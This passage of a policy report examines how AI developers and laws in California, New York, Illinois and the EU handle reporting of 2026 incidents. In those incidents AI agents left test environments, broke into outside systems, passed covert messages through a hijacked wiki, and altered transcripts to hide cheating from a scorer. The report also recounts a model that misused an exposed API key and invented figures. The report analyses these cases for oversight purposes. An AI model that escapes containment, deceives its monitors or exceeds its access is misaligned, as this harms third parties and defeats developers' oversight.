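The date on which Anthropic detected the visa forms is unknown. If it had noticed the first forms in May, it would presumably have stopped or repaired the test, but more forms went in during August. This suggests that the May forms went unnoticed for two months or longer, a delay similar to the one in Philadelphia. If Anthropic instead knew about the May forms and let a similar test run again, that would be a more serious failure. A report that gave the date of detection would show which of these happened.

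In both cases, the receiving agency could have found little on its own, because a false tip looks like any other tip and an incomplete visa application looks like a careless applicant's work. Services Australia likewise learned from an AI agent's developer that the agent had targeted it. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but it runs computing infrastructure and had security staff looking at its servers. An office that processes forms has little reason to suspect that a language model filled one in, so the developer is likely to be the only one to detect incidents like these.

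### An evaluation run by a government

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported an incident from one of its own evaluations. This incident is separate from the four break-ins in Anthropic's September assessment. The dates of the incident, its detection and any notice to outsiders are unknown.

Unlike the other cases, this one involved a test run by a government institute. In such tests, the institute's staff hold the records, and the model's developer may have to wait to be told about an incident. A reporting duty that falls only on developers would not cover the incident until the institute chose to tell the developer. The same would be true if a private evaluator ran the test. Contracts for outside testing could state who must notify the owner of an affected system. Otherwise, the developer and the tester can each assume that the other has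 done it.

### Where the time went

The table splits each delay into the time before and after the incident was detected. "Unknown" means that no date is established, so a notice marked "Unknown" may never have been sent.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication | Before and after detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to Services Australia | The same email; Services Australia told the Signals Directorate on 15 September | In the news by 24 September; OpenAI's account on 28 September | About 54 days before, then 29 days until notice |
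| Google: three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | Unknown |
| Anthropic: first three break-ins | Unknown | By 30 July | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August | Unknown | Unknown | By 9 September | At least six months before, then under six weeks until publication |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 9 October | More than four months in all for the May forms; division unknown |
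| Anthropic: false tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October, to the police | Police as before; White House briefing, date unknown | 9 October | Nine or ten weeks before, then at most two weeks until notice |
| UK AI Security Institute: own evaluation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The institute is part of the government; other notices unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only three of the seven rows have enough dates to split the delay into time before and after detection, and in all three most of it came before. Medicare is the only one in which the company has said that it waited to report until it knew more. Three cases are too few to generalize from. They are also a biased sample, because the table includes only incidents that somebody has found, and any incident still unread in a company's transcripts has a longer delay than these.

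OpenAI found the Medicare breach after the Hugging Face incident prompted it to re-examine old runs, and Anthropic found its January case on a second pass through its own transcripts. Both companies already had the evidence, and searching it earlier would have saved more time than reporting faster after the discovery. This is an argument for requiring companies to search their records at fixed intervals as well as report what they find. Such searches are expensive at this scale, which is one reason companies might prefer a rule that only requires notice.

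### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published rules for its own disclosures, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means that an AI system fails to follow human values and safety goals. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

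Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it. As Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain, each case goes onto one of three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for a public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Twelve business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no number of days given |

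The third track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties. Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can also delay the release of details on any track. Responsible disclosure is the practice of letting the owner of a vulnerable system fix it before anyone describes the weakness publicly. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation is complete, but the framework does not require it to.

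Fried and Sabin do not say when the six and twelve days begin. The count might start when an employee flags a case or when the reviewers assign it to a track. The second reading is more natural, since the deadline depends on the track, but it would make the commitment weaker, because a case could wait in review for a month and still meet a six-day deadline. On either reading the count starts after detection, so the framework would not have shortened the longest part of any delay in the table above.

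OpenAI reviews its disclosure decisions internally. Employees who think an incident should be disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them, but no further. Nobody outside the company learns how many cases employees flagged, how many the reviewers turned down or how long each one waited. This is hard to reconcile with the framework's own reasoning, quoted in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026), that decisions about the future of AI development should rest on evidence outsiders can examine for themselves. OpenAI does say it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators. Letting one of those regulators see a log of flagged cases would be a modest start.

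The definition of misalignment matters as much as the deadlines. In July, Anthropic still considered its first three break-ins closer to operational failures. If it had applied OpenAI's framework then, it could have decided in good faith that they did not show misalignment and that no deadline applied. The owner of a system that an agent has entered needs to know about it whether or not the incident shows misalignment.

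OpenAI published six reports with the framework, all about unreleased research models or training runs. In one, a model found someone's exposed API key (a credential that lets software use an online service) on a public code-hosting site and used it to look for company earnings figures. When it could not find them, it made them up. Chen attributed the incidents partly to models improving faster than OpenAI expected and partly to security controls too weak to catch such behaviour.

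The reports also illustrate how long detection can take. The earliest incident dates from October 2025, but OpenAI says it observed all six in the six months before publication. If both are right, the earliest incident went unobserved for at least four months. According to KSL's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, a Reuters story, OpenAI cautioned that the reports describe individual instances and do not show how often its models misbehave. Outsiders therefore cannot use them to estimate how many similar incidents remain unfound.

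### The deadlines applied to the Medicare case

If the framework had been in force and the count had started on 12 August, when the Medicare breach was already on file, a case ready for disclosure would have been due for publication by 20 August, and one that needed a minor investigation by 28 August. OpenAI sent its email 13 days after the later deadline, and its public account appeared a month after that deadline.

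Neither deadline would have applied, so the framework would have allowed OpenAI to act as it did. The Medicare breach involved a third party and was complicated enough that OpenAI was still adding to the list of affected Australian sites in October. OpenAI told Reuters that the Hugging Face breach would have gone onto the slowest track, and the Medicare breach has the same features.

There is a good reason for exempting such cases from quick publication. On 20 August Services Australia did not know that its portal had a weakness, and a public report that day would have alerted attackers at the same time as the agency. But that doesn't justify a delay in telling the agency, which could have started repairs at once. OpenAI's published deadlines cover public reports, and Fried and Sabin report no corresponding deadline for telling the victim. The framework's commitments on timing are therefore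 weakest in cases with an identifiable victim.

A better rule for a case like Medicare would set a short deadline for privately notifying the owner of the affected system and a later one for publication, to leave time for repairs. Australian officials had a practical reason to want these steps kept separate. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

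### Whether to send a preliminary notice

OpenAI says it waited in August because it meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It is reasonable to worry about reporting too early, since early findings are often wrong and a mistaken notice wastes the recipient's time. Services Australia spent two working days validating the September email, and analysts in its security operations centre worked on it overnight. If the weakness had turned out not to exist, that work would have been wasted, and staff might have treated the next notice less urgently.

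Anthropic's correction of its July account is not a good reason to delay reporting, because the company withdrew its interpretation of the model's conduct. The owners of the affected systems could act without that interpretation, as long as they knew that an agent had entered their systems, roughly when, and what it had accessed or changed. The correction was also effective, since readers of the September assessment could see which claims had changed and on what evidence.

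A preliminary notice can avoid most such mistakes by leaving out the cause. For the Medicare portal, OpenAI could have named the affected page and the date, said it was still checking whether the agent had reached personal records, and given the name of someone to call. The claim about personal records most needed further work, because a false reassurance about health data would have done real damage, which is a reason to mark the question as open in the first message and answer it in the second.

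The agencies received the findings in instalments even though OpenAI had waited before reporting, and the first instalment came a month later than it could have. The September email concerned the Medicare portal. Bot Mutiny put the number of affected Australian government systems at four on 3 October, and a week later it referred to a notice from OpenAI about a sixth site. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

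Early notice needs a threshold, because a developer that reported every suspicious transcript would overwhelm small agencies with alerts. The threshold could be that a person at the company has read the transcript and concluded that the agent probably reached a real outside system. OpenAI had passed that point in the Medicare case by 12 August, when its security team wrote the incident down.

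## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the state. Developers cannot change this requirement, whereas OpenAI can rewrite the disclosure rules it published in September 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, so SB 53 was the only one of the three in force during the breaches of summer 2026. California officials say that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face.

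### Who has to report in California

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

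These definitions apply whether or not the developer releases the model. The law covers the unreleased research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, if its training run was large enough. The state's reporting form must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A serious enough failure during training or testing can therefore be reportable.

All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined under the law for failing to do so. Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. A single maximum fine would be at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

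### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines as any of four things:

- **Weights.** Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authority, or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does.)
- **Catastrophe.** A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
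- **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer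 or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The weights, catastrophe and loss-of-control categories all require actual harm. Amendments to the bill narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final act contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The one in its chapter on whistleblowers also includes damage to property in the weights category, so a theft of weights that caused only financial loss would be a critical safety incident there but not under the reporting rules.

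The harm requirement can delay reports until it is too late to contain a threat. If a criminal group copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under SB 53 until someone was hurt, and by then the group could have passed the weights on. The law sets a faster, 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but an incident must still fit one of the four categories. If a model had escaped and was about to injure people for the first time, only the deception category could require a warning. These results are odd because the reports, according to the legislature's own findings, are supposed to give authorities early information about "ongoing and emerging risks".

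### What the developer sends, and to whom

Developers must report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. The 24-hour notice goes instead to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

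The form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use was involved. For the Hugging Face breach, a sentence or two about agents leaving a test and entering another company's servers could have met the description requirement. SB 53 does not require transcripts, the model version or a root-cause analysis. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but does not have to, and Cal OES has no power under the law to demand the underlying logs. The law also does not require the developer to tell the owner of an affected system.

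Large developers have a second duty that does not depend on an incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set themselves, they must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Cal OES could have learned this way about the message board that OpenAI staff noticed in late May, but only if OpenAI had included it in such an assessment. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that if a company has to report only on the risk assessments it carries out, and no rule sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

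Cal OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and governor an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information from the reports.

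### The Hugging Face breach under each category

The table sets the facts of the July breach against the definition.

| Category | What happened | Did it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. | No. Nobody is known to have suffered an injury, so even stolen frontier weights would not have been enough. |
| Catastrophe | Agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, two kinds of conduct that the definition names. | No. The known damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. |
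| Loss of control | Agents got out of their test environment and took administrator control of an internal service. | No. No death or bodily injury is known. |
| Deception | Agents altered transcripts and tried to make illicit answers look legitimate. | Arguable. |

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's homeland security division, told a state assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, recounted his testimony in September 2026 and quoted a later Cal OES statement that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The article does not include Cal OES's reasoning for each category. Three categories require harm, and the lack of any death, injury or enormous financial loss rules them out, leaving only the deception category.

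Arnold and Llerena considered the deception category in July, when little was public. They could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and noted that the agents might just have used every available means to finish the task. METR's report of 26 August supplied much of the missing evidence. It described altered transcripts and the agents' efforts to hide cheating from a scorer they expected to read those transcripts. OpenAI ran the scorer and kept the transcripts, so this looks like deception aimed at the developer.

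It is less certain that the agents were trying to subvert "controls or monitoring". A check that reads transcripts for signs of cheating is monitoring in the ordinary sense. OpenAI had never switched this check on, but SB 53 does not expressly require the deception to succeed. A company lawyer could reply that the agents were trying to get a better score, not to subvert OpenAI's security controls, and that the alterations METR found were small and conspicuous.

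The breach also happened during an evaluation. The statute's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit "this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff, also attach the exclusion to the deception category alone. Some press accounts describe the exclusion more broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in July 2026, states that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

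Some exclusion is necessary because developers run tests that give a model every opportunity to deceive, and if each success were reportable, the most careful testers would file the most reports. But a test can elicit more than its designers intended. KQED describes a test in which a researcher challenged an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a sealed-off system and report back. The model did so, then also built a route to the wider internet. If a model in such a test also hid its tracks from the developer without any prompting, the company could argue that the test was designed to elicit all of this behaviour. SB 53 does not settle how closely the behaviour has to match what the test was designed to elicit.

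The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met it, because the financial harm was limited, nobody was hurt, and stealing test answers is far from causing mass casualties. However, the agents attacked a real company without supervision, and the definition of catastrophic risk mentions autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control. The statute also sets no baseline for measuring the increase. A company could reach different conclusions depending on whether it compared the incident with its previous model, its own last risk assessment or what the public already knew.

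Cal OES's conclusion was defensible on 10 August, but it is weaker now because METR's evidence of deception came out 16 days later. A cautious developer could have filed a report in September under the deception category. A developer that preferred not to report could have argued that the condition about catastrophic risk was not met. The law leaves so much room for judgement that a decision not to report may be impossible to prove wrong.

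### What differs in New York and Illinois

New York amended its law, the RAISE Act, in early 2026, and the amended reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws. Arnold and Llerena report that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. The four categories that Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists for Illinois also match California's. The Hugging Face breach would therefore have raised the same doubts in all three states. The laws differ mainly in timing and in who receives the report.

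| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | A determination that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |

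Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois reporting deadlines, including a 24-hour rule for imminent danger like those in the other states. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 gives the Illinois law's effective date. The New York statute refers to the recipient of incident reports only as "the office". Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the signing in December 2025 placed that office in the Department of Financial Services.

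When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. In California, a company could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers decide that the event qualifies. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal review would not postpone the deadline.

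The Hugging Face breach shows how these deadlines could work in practice. Suppose OpenAI had been required to report that agents had taken over an internal service as a message board, and that its responders had learned enough to trigger the deadline when they investigated the alert of 27 June. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the attack on Hugging Face was already under way. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the agents first got in. Notifying a state office would not in itself have stopped the test, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing and why it mattered. That might have alerted the leaders who, by OpenAI's account, did not know about the message board in July.

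New York's office has wider powers to share what it receives. It may send incident reports to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. It may also share the summaries of risk from internal use, which California's sharing provision does not mention. New York's office may weigh trade secrets and security before sharing, whereas California's officials must strongly consider them. In Illinois, the attorney general receives the incident report directly. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for limiting the sharing of internal-use assessments, and argue that this information is much less useful if it stays in an Illinois agency.

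New York also requires a large developer to get the office's agreement before sending its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas California lets the developer set a reasonable schedule itself. All three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own. New York also requires a developer that takes this route to send the office a copy of every federal report when it files it, so the state would still learn of incidents.

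New York's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2028, a year after California's. New York's must include any changes to the law that the office recommends, while California's only has to cover the incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar report in Illinois that also includes recommendations.

Illinois goes furthest on verification because it requires independent audits. According to Greenberg Traurig, auditors must assess a developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the act. An auditor could therefore ask to see how a company decided that an incident fell below the threshold. This would address a complaint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance with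 SB 53 and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Whether the threshold is too high

One good reason to require few reports is that an emergency services office has no use for thousands of minor ones. A broad requirement could produce that many, since Anthropic's search for break-ins alone flagged millions of transcripts. Requiring a death or an injury is also a fairly clear test, which makes the duty easier to follow and enforce. Politics mattered too, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier and more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he had worked hard with the governor to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign, and that he still considered SB 53 strong.

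By September Wiener was saying that the veto of SB 1047 had been a mistake and that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He had an interest in saying so, because he was running for Congress partly on his AI record, but the incidents of 2026 do support a lower threshold. None of the known cases of agents breaking out of their limits this year clearly met the existing one. The PyPI upload, the entry into Australia's Medicare portal, the visa forms and the false murder tip caused no known injury, and none came close to $1 billion in damage. Mission Local adds that SB 53 also did not cover unauthorised access by Meta's models, or a May incident, uncovered by Reuters, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

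The claim that the threshold produces clear reports also has limits. The three categories that require harm are clear, but they mostly cover events that a government would hear about anyway. The deception category is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt, and it is the hardest to interpret. Arnold and Llerena add that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or showed increased risk until someone investigates it, and one purpose of a report is to prompt that investigation.

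They would require a report for loss of control or deception even without proof of harm, and would add events that reveal unexpected capabilities or security failures. Agencies could adjust the list as they gain experience. They think the extra burden would be acceptable because the existing forms require so little information, and they would keep narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures. This addresses the burden on developers better than the risk of overloading the office, since staff would still have to read the forms. A wider trigger would need its own limit, such as confirmed access to someone else's system.

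OpenAI chose what to disclose about the July incident and could have chosen otherwise. It announced its role a day after discovering it, and KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. At the time of KQED's report, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and outsiders could not tell whether other developers had nothing to report or had kept quiet. Arnold and Llerena note that, under a voluntary system, companies that disclose information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A reporting duty for every frontier developer would remove that disadvantage.

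### Reports filed and changes under discussion

As of early December 2026, no report of a critical safety incident to Cal OES is publicly known, but the reports are confidential, so some may exist. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's California Agency Reports (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). If it records no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether developers had no qualifying incidents or failed to report them.

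*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, defends the general approach of SB 53. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks to inform later laws, in which companies disclose what they know and the state checks it. It also says California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The reporting rule has contributed little by that standard so far, since the best evidence about the year's breaches came from voluntary disclosures. Several contributors to the report have since changed jobs. One is now at Cal OES, one is at Anthropic, and one of the advisers is at OpenAI.

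*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported on 22 August that OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) linked the request to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

At an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan said that she and her colleagues would put forward a package of bills as soon as the legislature was back in session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Newsom, who leaves office in January, had ordered state agencies in September to develop recommendations on AI safety. As of the hearing, the package had not been put forward and its effect on the reporting threshold was unknown.

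Newsom's office told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolve. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the law requires the Department of Technology to recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The required review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. It could therefore lead to more companies having to report, but the legislature would have to decide on its own initiative whether they should report more kinds of incident.

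California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Holtzclaw's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) also describes a complaint about inadequate safeguards. According to the state's emergency services office, OpenAI had no duty to report the incident.

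## The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, although California officials say the company had no duty to report it to them. The EU's AI Act does not require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage before a developer must report. Under its current wording, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The condition that a model be placed on the market matters because the agents that broke into other people's systems in 2026 were mostly running in tests.

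### Two duties and one definition

The Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 55, applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

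Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. They must report serious incidents to the member states' market surveillance authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). Under a July 2026 amendment described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), reports go to the AI Office instead if the provider built the system on its own general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designated ChatGPT as such a platform or search engine around the start of September, Euronews (2026) reported.

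Both duties use the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- serious disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, if it is also irreversible
- a breach of EU rules that exist to protect fundamental rights
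- serious harm to property or the environment

All four categories are outcomes, so the definition does not cover an agent that escapes from a test and harms nothing. Unlike the Californian definition, it also has no category for a model that deceives its developer. The word "indirectly" widens the definition, but the Act does not set a threshold for "serious", and DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism of its vague terms. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, but only for Article 73. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the assessment of property damage under this guidance depends partly on the significance of the property and whether the damage is permanent.

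The two duties are at different stages. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, as Cooley notes, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under it until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

Article 73 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers almost no systems until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply. The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July. The amended *Article 113* postpones the sections that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. The postponed sections will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Companies can therefore treat December 2027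 as Article 73's practical start. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have had to report any of the year's break-ins under Article 73, since an agent doing hacking exercises is not a high-risk system.

### What Commitment 9 requires

"Without undue delay" gives no number of days. The numbers are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter deals with serious incidents, and its deadlines mostly copy those of Article 73:

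| Result of the incident | Code of Practice (models) | Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | No such category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days (2 for a widespread infringement) |

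Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company needs only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

The initial report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and a description of the material that shows the model's involvement. It must also state the company's response, taken or planned, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company notes anything still unknown. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution and adds a root-cause analysis, which covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The final report also includes related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

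This order would have suited the Medicare case, where OpenAI delayed its first notice for four weeks so that it could send a complete account. Taylor Wessing notes that Article 73 likewise allows an incomplete first report. The Commission also published a template for reports on systemic-risk models in November 2025, and act legal points out that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Signatories must keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years, compared with the six-month minimum for logs elsewhere in the Act. The five-year rule applies only to material that a company has connected with an incident, so the company could still delete a transcript that nobody had flagged.

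The five-day deadline for reporting the Hugging Face incident would have fallen on 25 July, since OpenAI recognised the agents as its own on 20 July. An earlier deadline arguably applied, because OpenAI's responders found on 5 and 6 July that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach in its own right, a report on it was due by 11 July, the day the agents first got into Hugging Face.

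A company that has not signed the Code must still obey Article 55. It has to report without undue delay, though it can argue about how many days that means, and it must use another adequate method to show the Commission that it complies. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and one of its models also entered an outside company's systems in 2026. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, so missing a five-day deadline is not automatically illegal. But the missed deadline would be evidence against the company in a dispute about undue delay, and the Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

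### Three OpenAI incidents

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest of OpenAI's three known cases under these rules. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September 2026) confirms that OpenAI reported this incident to the AI Office. The filing date is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the 25 July deadline.

The second case concerns a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI agents occupied the site for two months in the spring and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers revealed this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew about it weeks before they said anything publicly.

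OpenAI had handled the wiki incident as misalignment. It had followed its ordinary security procedure for the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. It had signed a code with deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but those deadlines depend on the type of harm. The agents stole nothing from the wiki and caused no measured harm, so none of the deadlines clearly applied.

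OpenAI eventually filed a report. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when OpenAI had filed it. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, but Regnier's statement is the better evidence because he was speaking on the record for the body that receives the reports. The filing date matters because, if OpenAI filed only after the researchers went public, its leaders had either withheld a reportable incident for weeks or thought it was not reportable and changed their minds under pressure. Regnier added that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take.

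The third case involves RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the programming language Ruby. Independent security researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that the company could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

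The spokesperson is known to have confirmed only that no report had arrived. Some coverage goes further and treats this as a breach of the law. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that Brussels has admitted OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required. Whether a report was due depends on whether the agents broke into the registry. If they did, OpenAI should have reported within five days of learning that its model was involved, which means by 16 September at the latest if it first learned from the researchers. If they tried and failed, the event was a near miss, which the Code calls for companies to report only as background to another incident. OpenAI's logs and transcripts should show whether the agents got in.

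Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly because, by Euractiv's account, the company reported only the Hugging Face case, apparently the most serious of the three. The wiki report complicates that inference, since a company that had settled on a narrow reading would have had no reason to file it.

### Whether a hack counts as a serious incident

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The wording of Article 3(49) makes even the Hugging Face breach a close case.

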